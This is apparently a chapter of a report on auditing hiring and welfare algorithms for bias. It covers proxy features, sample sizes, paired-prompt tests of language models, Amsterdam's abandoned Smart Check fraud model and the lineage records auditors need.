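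Deleting the attributes does not remove bias that enters through correlated features. Suppose a tool never receives applicants' sex but selects 50% of people without a career break and 10% of people with one. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men have had a break, the selection rates are:

women: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%

The impact ratio is 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule. Also deleting the career-break field would have a limited effect, because the model could estimate a break from the applicant's age and years of experience. Deleting every feature that correlates with sex would leave the model little to base predictions on. Leaving group membership out of the inputs can even cause errors, as with the HbA1c blood test for diabetes.

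*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes sorting the inputs into legitimate factors and proxies for protected attributes, then changing the proxies to see whether the decision changes. The paper acknowledges that this sorting will miss some proxies. Developers need group data to find the proxies, as in the Dutch student-grant case, and this is another reason to keep the protected attribute.

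### Interpretable models and the accuracy dispute

An auditor can read some models directly to see, for example, how much they penalize a career break. A **scorecard** might add 15 points for a relevant qualification and subtract 10 for a gap in employment. An **additive model** replaces the points with a curve for each feature, which the auditor can plot. The curve for experience might rise for ten years and then level off. A **concept bottleneck** is a neural network with two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "has managed a team", and the second makes the decision from those concepts alone. An auditor can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see whether the decision changes, although the concept scores sometimes carry extra information that their names don't suggest.

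Developers can't read an ordinary neural network as they can a scorecard, so they explain it after training, typically with a second method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, and this estimate can be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* explains decisions with a linear stand-in for the real model, and says that the explanation is exact for the stand-in but incomplete if the real model is strongly non-linear. Developers need group data with either kind of model, because even a scorecard shows only the penalty for a career break, not how many women it affects.

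The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on records with meaningful columns, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. The opposing argument is that flexible models can find combinations of features that a sum of separate effects misses. Zhang and Chu's study provides some recent evidence, although they were studying something else. They trained three types of model on four public datasets and also asked a 4-billion-parameter language model to judge the same records without any training on them. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

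| Task | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| Employment | 0.870 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.821 |
| Mortgage approval | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.650 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.671 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.552 |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does, came within about 0.01 of the best model for income and readmission. It was about 0.035 behind for employment and mortgages. Zhang and Chu did not tune their models, and tuning might narrow or widen these gaps. They also did not test additive models, which might do better. Logistic regression with hundreds of inputs is harder to read than a scorecard with ten lines.

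For tables of records, using a simple model sometimes reduces accuracy noticeably and sometimes hardly at all. A developer can measure the difference with little effort by training a simple model first, and can justify a more complex one if it is clearly better. Otherwise, choosing the model an auditor can read sacrifices very little accuracy. The argument for simple models is weaker for raw text, images and sound, which have no meaningful columns for a scorecard to use.

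### Why a model's capacity matters to an auditor

Simple models also make it harder for a developer to deceive an auditor. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a developer that shows the auditor a fair model and then replaces it. Because the auditor can repeat old questions, the replacement must give the same answers on every case in the audit, but it may differ on all others. The amount the demographic parity gap can change depends on the model's capacity, roughly its ability to fit any pattern of answers.

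If a type of model can fit every possible pattern, the range of gaps consistent with the audit has a width of:

2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The width can be at most 2, because the gap can run from −100 to +100 percentage points. Testing 10% of each group reduces the width only to 1.8. For example, suppose the model selects 30% of the people tested in each group. The replacement could select everyone else in group A and nobody else in group B, giving selection rates of 93% and 3%, or it could do the reverse. Choosing cleverly whom to test does not help, because the formula depends only on how many people the auditor tests in each group. Godinot and colleagues proved that no strategy can do better than random sampling against such a model.

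Godinot and colleagues also tested real types of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of the records. On the two larger datasets, linear models and small neural networks left a developer little room to manipulate the result. On a dataset about income, some settings of tree-based models allowed almost the full range of manipulation. The settings that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so an honest developer would often choose an auditable model without trying to. But a dishonest developer could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or a certificate that the developer must produce.

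This result is about developers who cheat. If the model stays the same, an auditor can use a random sample to measure the gap in a huge neural network as precisely as in a scorecard. The developer can remove most of the problem by freezing the model version and letting the auditor confirm later that this version is still in use.

### What open models make possible

Outside researchers can run experiments on a fully open model that they can't run on a closed one. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, along with the training data and its exact order. They used these to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. For models of four sizes, they repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, using the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For one model, they also did this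 with the last 21%.

They then gave the models two bias tests. WinoBias uses sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and checks whether a model links the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation. Stereotypical answers fell at every model size, and the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. CrowS-Pairs checks whether a model finds a stereotyping sentence more probable than a similar one without the stereotype. That bias also fell, most clearly in the larger models, while scores on a general language test barely dropped. The CrowS-Pairs scores were noisy, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias or the test was unstable. Because only the pronouns changed, the experiment showed that they cause some of the measured bias, which comparing two models trained on different data could not have shown.

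Nadkarni and colleagues tested the idea again in 2025 on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Early in training, they changed pronouns to oppose the stereotype, but only in documents that mentioned occupations for which the model showed bias. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both model sizes they tried. Some bias remained, so pronouns near job titles are only part of the cause.

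Yahia and colleagues measured bias at more than 780 checkpoints. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pre-training, and later stages changed it little. They also compared models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two bias tests but moved race scores in opposite directions, so a developer who used only one test could have drawn the wrong conclusion about race. They conclude that developers have to tackle bias during pre-training, but this goes somewhat too far because the later training they studied was not designed to reduce bias. Their main tests also measured the probability a model assigns to sentences, which may not reflect the bias in a chatbot's answers.

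Open data also let researchers isolate the effect of the training method. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared pairs of models trained on the same text in different ways. Models trained to fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than models trained to predict the next word.

More developers now publish this kind of evidence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints and data mixtures from every major training stage, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers all its training data for download in numbered versions. Open models may perform somewhat worse, though the gap is not always large. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model scores within a few points of strong models whose developers publish weights but not data, at least in mathematics and coding.

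### Building on another company's model

A company can also build a hiring tool on a language model that another company runs, using it through an API. The builder can test the finished tool for bias without the supplier's help, compare prompts, test its own parser and filters, and move the cutoff. But if it finds a disparity, it can't examine the model's training data or checkpoints to learn where the disparity began. Yahia and colleagues' results suggest that the model may have acquired it long before the builder wrote a prompt.

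The builder also depends on the supplier to keep the model the same. A name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias that the supplier can point to a newer model, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one dated snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that with an alias, the weights, prompts and safety filters can all change without notice. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on a materials science task for 18 months and found that performance shifted sharply within a day after one update. Using a dated name is free, but not every supplier offers one. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), OpenAI offered dated names in spring 2026, but Anthropic and Google did not. An undated name may still refer to a fixed model, but the builder has to trust the supplier not to change it.

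*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what a closed supplier could provide: a choice of exact version, access to old versions for a reasonable period, and assurances that both can be trusted. For a bias audit, the builder should also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests at each training stage, and for notice of changes in numerical precision, which can turn a narrow pass into a fail. The builder should get these commitments in the contract, because it will have little leverage once the product depends on the model.

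| How the builder gets the model | What it can test alone | What it still needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Through an alias | The product as it is today | A fixed version, and everything in the next row |
| Through a dated snapshot | The same named version, repeatedly | Notice of changes in how the model runs; facts about training |
| As downloadable weights | A version it controls, including its internals and precision | Training data and earlier checkpoints |
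| As a fully open model | All of the above, plus the effect of data and training stages | Very little |

Downloading the weights gives the builder the most control and restricts its choices the least, but the builder then has to pay for the computers and run the model itself. If the builder uses a snapshot instead, the supplier will eventually retire the version that the auditor tested, so the builder should keep its test cases and set aside money for a new audit.

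## Running bias tests from training data to finished system

A developer who has chosen a bias measure, obtained group data and saved each version of the model can start testing long before the product is finished. The first tests use the training records, later tests use checkpoints and candidate models, and the last use the finished system together with the people who will work with it.

### Checking the data and the labels

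Before training, the developer can count the people from each group in the data and compare their shares with those in the population the system will serve. The count should also cover every combination of group and label, because a well-represented group can still have few examples of one label. For example, a training set of 10,000 past applicants might include 600 disabled people, close to their share of the workforce. If managers hired only 12 of them, the model has 12 examples of a successful disabled applicant.

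The developer should also ask how each record got into the data. A welfare office knows the truth only about the cases it investigated, and if investigators picked those cases on a hunch, the data describe the people they suspected rather than everyone who applied.

Labels need a separate test, in which the developer draws a random sample of records from each group, removes names and other clues to group membership, and asks two reviewers to label every record again independently. Suppose the reviewers check 300 "unqualified" labels for men and 300 for women, and overturn 5% of the men's and 15% of the women's. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the original labels probably understated women's qualifications. If the two reviewers often disagree with each other, the definition of "qualified" is too vague to train on. This test can't reveal a prejudice that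 the reviewers share with the managers who wrote the original labels.

### Comparing checkpoints and candidate models

To find where in training a disparity appears, the developer can run the same set of cases through every checkpoint and measure the disparity each time. Because the cases stay the same, differences between the people in them can't explain a change in the disparity from one checkpoint to the next. The same method can be used to compare candidate models, or one model before and after compression.

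Several free toolkits do the arithmetic:

- Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, calculates any performance measure separately for each group or combination of groups, then the differences and ratios between them. It can also estimate margins of error by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data.
- AI Fairness 360, from IBM, has more than 70 measures. Some apply to the training data before there is a model, and one checks whether similar people get similar results. It also includes methods for correcting bias.
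- Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, takes a table of decisions, outcomes and groups and reports each group's error rates as a ratio to those of a reference group.
- Google's What-If Tool lets a tester edit one person's record on screen and see whether the prediction changes.

For language models, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness run published sets of test questions and score the answers.

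None of these programs can check whether the labels are right, and all of them will calculate a gap to three decimal places from data on 30 people, which is too few to support that precision. The results also don't directly show whether a system discriminates in the legal sense. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far such methods match the legal test for discrimination. This is despite a series of Dutch guides, including the city of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022).

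### How many people a test needs

Any test uses a sample, so the measured gap differs from the true one by chance. If the system selects a share *a* of the *n* people tested in one group and a share *b* of the *m* people tested in the other, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) ÷ n + b(1 − b) ÷ m]

With selection rates near 30%, this gives:

| People tested in each group | Margin on the gap, either way |
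|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

A bias test on too few people will often miss a large gap. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, which fails the four-fifths rule. A test of 100 people from each group would have less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and a developer whose test missed it could truthfully report finding none. Testing about 290 people per group would raise the chance to 80%.

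To show that a system is acceptable, as the draft European standard requires, the developer needs an upper limit on the true gap. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the test shows a gap of 2. At one-sided 95% confidence, the upper limit is the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors, so those 1.645 standard errors have to fit into the remaining 3 points. With selection rates near 30%, this requires:

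n = 1.645² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,260 people per group

A careful developer would plan for more than 1,260 people per group. With that number, a developer whose system has a true gap of 2 points would fail about half the time, because about half of all tests will show a larger gap. An 80% chance of passing requires about 2,900 people per group.

Testing error rates requires even larger samples, because each rate is calculated from only part of the group. The hiring tool with 1,000 applicants per group selected 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, so the measured gap in true-positive rates was zero. But only 500 people in group A and 200 in group B were qualified, which puts the upper limit on the gap at 5.5 points. A provider required to show that the gap was within the 5-point tolerance would therefore have failed.

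### False alarms and overused test sets

Developers rarely run one test. Four measures for each of five groups already make 20, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This assumes that the tests are independent. Tests on the same people overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but it is still well above 5%. Developers who investigate every alarm will waste time on some that are only noise, but if they come to expect false alarms, they may start to dismiss real ones.

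The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a threshold of 0.25%, which brings the overall risk of a false alarm back below 5%. The correction also widens the margin, from 4.0 to 6.2 points at 1,000 people per group, so the tests miss more real disparities. A developer could even add pointless tests to make the correction so strict that a real gap counts as "insignificant". The auditor should therefore insist on a list of tests written in advance.

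No such correction is needed when the developer has to show that every gap is below its tolerance. A system with one excessive gap can pass overall only if it passes the test for that gap, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are. Extra tests then increase the risk that a good system fails by chance, which gives the developer a reason to collect more data rather than avoid looking for gaps.

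A test set also becomes less useful as developers repeatedly choose models by their scores on it. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each is tested on 1,000 people per group. If the chance errors were independent, the best-looking candidate would show a gap of about 1.2 points on average, but its gap on new people would still be 5. In practice, the candidates are tested on the same people, so their errors are similar and the understatement is smaller, but it grows with every round of adjustments. Developers can end up with a model that fits the peculiarities of those 2,000 people even if they aren't trying to cheat.

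The usual protection is to split the data in advance into one part for training, another for comparing candidate models, and a third that stays untouched until the release test. Someone outside the development team should hold the third part and log every use of it. If the model fails the release test and the team corrects it, the next one needs data from at least some new people.

### Small and intersecting groups

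A system can treat the sexes equally and ethnic groups equally, and still treat some combinations of sex and ethnicity badly. For example, if four groups are the same size and a tool selects 40% of majority men and minority women but only 20% of minority men and majority women, the selection rate is 30% for both sexes and for both ethnic groups.

Testing every combination of characteristics quickly leaves too little data for each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups, so 10,000 applicants would average 125 per group. The margin of error on the gap between two groups of that size is over 11 points, and there are 3,160 possible pairs. Statisticians can make the estimates more stable by moving each small group's rate towards those of similar groups, but this assumes that the groups are alike, which is what the test is meant to check.

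Michael Kearns and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the auditor train a second model to search for the worst-treated subgroup, giving more weight to larger ones. Because the search covers so many subgroups, it will always find one that appears to be treated worse, so the auditor has to confirm the result on people who were not part of the search.

An auditor who can choose whom to test can save a lot of effort by choosing well. In a random sample of 1,000 people, with 900 from group A and 100 from group B, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is 9.5 percentage points. Testing 500 from each group instead reduces it to 5.7 points. **Adaptive sampling** goes further by using the results so far to choose the next case.

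*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes an adaptive method for finding the largest gap in selection rates among several groups. The auditor submits one person from each group at a time. The developer returns only the differences between the decisions, for example +1 if the system selects the first person and rejects the second, or 0 if it treats them alike. The auditor's program tracks which patterns of differences are still possible for a model of that type. It next submits people for whom those patterns give different results, because it can already deduce the results for the others.

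Ajarra and Basu tested this method on three public datasets. After 1,000 queries, it was generally more accurate than ordinary sampling, although a rival method that reconstructs the whole model sometimes made no error. On a linear model that predicts reoffending, with two groups, Ajarra and Basu's estimate was off by about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for an earlier adaptive method. A more robust version queries the model about several similar sets of people and uses the most common answer, in case the developer falsifies some answers. When falsification was frequent, this version's error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

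The method also shows where the disparity is concentrated. In the reoffending data, the estimated gap was larger for people who were not White and had several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn that this pattern does not prove that arrests cause the gap. The auditor also needs a pool of cases that resembles the people the system will serve, because choosing queries carefully cannot correct for an unrepresentative pool. If the developer has hardly any records of a small group, the auditor still has to find more people from that group.

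### Question sets and paired prompts for language models

A general-purpose language model has no fixed population of applicants and often makes no yes-or-no decision, so testers write the cases themselves. One widely used collection is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions covering nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion, as well as some combinations of them.

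Each BBQ question comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text might mention a grandfather and his grandson trying to order a taxi by phone, then ask which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. The other version adds a sentence that settles the matter, sometimes against the stereotype. The bias score for the second version is:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers that name a person) − 1

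The bias score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no preference. For the ambiguous version, testers multiply this score by the share of wrong answers, so a model that correctly declines to guess scores close to zero. A model that always declines would look unbiased on the ambiguous questions but get all the others wrong, so testers need both versions.

A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a hiring tool is unbiased. The benchmark's questions are about stereotypes, not CVs, and they have been public for years, so a model's training data may include them.

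**Paired prompts** test the decision more directly. The tester submits two CVs that are identical except for a name or another mark of group membership. The idea comes from field experiments such as that of Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with typically White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

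Pairing also makes a test more precise, because the two versions have identical qualifications. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 CVs, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 80 cases the model selects only the man's version, and in 50 only the woman's. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Separate samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would give a margin of about 4 points. But changing only the name won't reveal the harm to women from a rule that penalises career breaks, because both versions show the same breaks.

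Results from such experiments differ on who is at a disadvantage. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested language models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. In a large 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues had chat models score CVs and found small differences that favoured women but worked against Black men. A test called JobFair found bias against male candidates.

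Some of this variation comes from the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a finding of little or no bias holds when the prompt is more realistic. They varied the names on information technology CVs to signal race and sex, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With the simple version of the prompt, which copied earlier studies, four open models showed race gaps of less than 2 points.

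The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta, the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

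The researchers also replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, at either a historically Black university or a mostly White one nearby. Some models then favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. This result is less certain than the one for names, because college membership may also signal things other than race.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex changed, and neither appeared in the written reasoning. An auditor therefore has to compare the decisions on versions of a CV that differ in race or sex.

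The researchers had more success with a correction inside the model. They recorded its activations for many texts about Black and White people, averaged them for each group, and took the difference as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model runs, the correction moves its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by up to 3.7 points for the others. The correction requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API can't apply it.

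The experiment was still simpler than real hiring. Most prompts had no detailed job description, and the researchers compared only two races and two sexes. Developers have since replaced the models, but the lesson for testers probably applies to newer ones too. A bias test should use the exact prompt, company details and selection rule of the live product.

### The release test and the pilot

For the release test, the developer freezes the version, writes down the groups, measures and tolerances, and then runs the whole product once on the untouched data, at its live settings. The test cases should be recent, because a model that was fair to applicants three years ago may not be fair to this year's applicants.

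Even a perfect release test doesn't measure how people act on the tool's results. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men and 30% of women, and recruiters then reject 10% of the shortlisted men and 30% of the shortlisted women. The final rates are 27% and 21%, an impact ratio of 0.78. A pilot can detect this gap, and is safest if it begins in "shadow mode", where the tool scores real applications but nobody acts on the scores. The employer can then randomly assign applications to recruiters who see the scores and recruiters who don't, and compare the final decisions by demographic group. Without the recruiters who don't see the scores, the employer can't tell whether the tool improved on the previous process.

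The team will want to check results as they arrive, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In 2023, Ben Chugg and colleagues proposed a method that limits this risk. The auditor starts with one imaginary euro and bets part of it on each new set of decisions. If the system treats the groups equally, the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%, whatever the betting strategy. An auditor who reaches 20 euros can stop at once and report a disparity. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues for a similar approach throughout a system's life, in which fairness is treated as a limit and the auditor continually estimates the risk that the system has crossed it.

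### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through nearly all of these stages with a model for its welfare office, and stopped after seeing the pilot results. The city disclosed code, documents and several versions of the model after journalists filed a public records request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents their analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is a copy of the story they reported with MIT Technology Review.

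When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to have the application investigated. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to make the caseworker's decision instead. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of coverage in the newspaper Trouw.

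The design followed much of the standard advice. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that staff can inspect feature by feature. It used 15 features, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, and describes three further steps that staff take before any decision on a benefit.

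The training data were weaker. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some features, including age. The council still opposed the project, and wrote in March 2022 that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

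The city then ran a careful trial without consequences for applicants. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. For the first model, Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
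| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is practical because it requires only the results of the investigations and the size of each group, but it also made the disparity look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated needlessly on the city's measure, and 70% more likely when only people who did not need investigating were counted. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse.

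Other comparisons showed disparities on the city's own measure. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few developers do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. In a common version of this method, each record gets the weight:

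weight = (share of records from the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both

Suppose a dataset has 500 records from non-Western applicants and 500 from Western applicants, and 350 of the non-Western records and 250 of the Western ones have the label "investigation-worthy". Each non-Western record with that label gets a weight of 0.86, and each Western one gets 1.2. Records without the label get 1.33 if they are non-Western and 0.8 if they are Western. In the weighted data, 60% of each group's records have the label, so the model is less likely to associate it with features that stand in for nationality.

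After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate, though the published accounts are unclear about whether the comparison was with the earlier model or with caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the journalists found that the disadvantage for full-time parents had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic would not protect, for example, women with a migration background.

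The pilot on live applications ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

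Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which most cases were suspicious. Raising the threshold would have been easy but would not necessarily have removed the bias. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 points is within the margin of error of 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

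The earlier success is also open to doubt. The city probably judged the reweighted model on the same applications that had revealed the first model's bias. If so, the pilot was the reweighted model's first test on new people. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. In the Pulitzer Center's copy of the story, however, a human reviewed the same applications.

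The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. On 17 April, after a technical session on the model and its bias, council members agreed to stop developing it, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

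Stopping was reasonable on this evidence, since the model had failed at its main task as well as on fairness. But stopping did not make the welfare office fair, because the city went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

The journalists could check so much because the city ran their tests on the real records and gave them only the counts of correct and incorrect flags. The counts covered eight demographic comparisons, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. But when the city reran its own analysis for them, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

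## The records and tools an auditor needs to retrace development

To recreate its split between training and test data, Amsterdam would have needed only a list of about 3,400 case numbers in two columns. Records like this are cheap to save while the work is going on and often impossible to reconstruct later. An outsider who wants to establish how a model came to be needs at least:

- the source and date of every dataset, and each rule that removed records from it, with the number of people it removed from each group
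- every version of the instructions for the people who labelled the data, and how often those people disagreed
- the exact code, software versions, settings and random seed
- a list of all training runs, including the ones the team abandoned
- the candidate models the team rejected, with their results for each group
- every test result, including failures, as counts and not only as ratios
- the main decisions, with the date, the person responsible, the alternatives and the reasons.

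Software can save most development records automatically, but someone has to write down the reasons for choices as the team makes them. If a team explains a choice only after a complaint, an auditor can't tell whether the explanation is sincere or an excuse. Records of abandoned runs and rejected models help an auditor judge how much of the chosen model's bias score is due to luck.

### Tracing one rejection back to the data

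An auditor investigating a model needs to trace each file, training run and version back to whatever it came from. Each one therefore gets an identifier, and its record lists the identifiers of its sources. This chain of records is the model's lineage. A file name is a poor identifier because someone can change the file and keep the name, so the developer also stores the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and a good method makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash.

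Suppose a hiring tool rejects a woman who has worked part-time for most of her career, and she complains. An auditor can work backwards from the decision:

| Record | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| Decision log | Application 48213 scored 61 on version 3.2, and the cutoff was 65 |
| Model register | The weights in version 3.2 came from training run 118 |
| Training run | Run 118 used dataset D7; the record also gives the code version, settings and seed |
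| Dataset | A filter produced D7 from a personnel file, E2, and cut it from 12,000 employees to 9,900 |
| Filter and decision note | The filter dropped anyone working under 30 hours a week because the team thought their ratings were hard to compare |

At each step, the auditor hashes the file the developer hands over and compares the result with the recorded hash. When the auditor reruns the filter on E2, it removes 1,800 of the 6,000 women and 300 of the 6,000 men, so the model learned what a good employee looks like from full-time staff only. This is a plausible but unproven cause of the rejection. To test it, the developer can restore the 2,100 records, retrain with several seeds and the other settings unchanged, and check whether applicants with part-time careers score higher.

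Now suppose the developer kept D7 but overwrote E2. The auditor would find 4,200 women and 5,700 men in the training data but could not tell whether the employer had fewer women or the filter had removed them. The hash of E2 would not help, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. An ambiguous model name in the decision log does more damage. If the log gives only "version 3" and the developer used that name for three models, the auditor doesn't know which training run to examine, however well the developer documented all of them.

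Some gaps in the records are lawful. For example, privacy law may require a developer to delete one person's record, and the dataset will then no longer match its stored hash. The developer should log the deletion, store a new hash and keep each group's count from before the deletion.

A dishonest developer could also rewrite the log. To make this harder, the program can include the previous entry's hash when it calculates each new one:

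hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function. Altering entry 40 changes its hash and every later one. But a developer who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so the developer has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone else, such as the auditor. Even then, the auditor can use the chain to check only whether the log has changed since the deposit, not whether its entries were true when they were written.

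Much of the software needed to retrace development is free. Git, which most programmers use, identifies each version of the code by a hash. DVC does the same for datasets, and MLflow records the settings and results of training runs.

### Datasheets and model cards

Most of today's documentation written for people rather than programs goes back to two proposals. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a **datasheet**, as electronic components do. The datasheet's questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and what it is suitable for. One question is whether the creators saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version. Answering it would have exposed the missing file E2.

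In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the **model card**, a short document on a model's intended uses, test data and limitations, with results for each group and for combinations of groups. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

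Both ideas spread quickly. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displays a card on a model's page, and large developers now publish long "system cards" when they release a model. But many cards are incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of them on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out the sections on evaluation and limitations, where a bias result would appear. Even a complete card is a summary, and an auditor can't use it to trace a decision unless it gives the identifiers of the files behind its figures.

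### What Article 11 and Annex IV require

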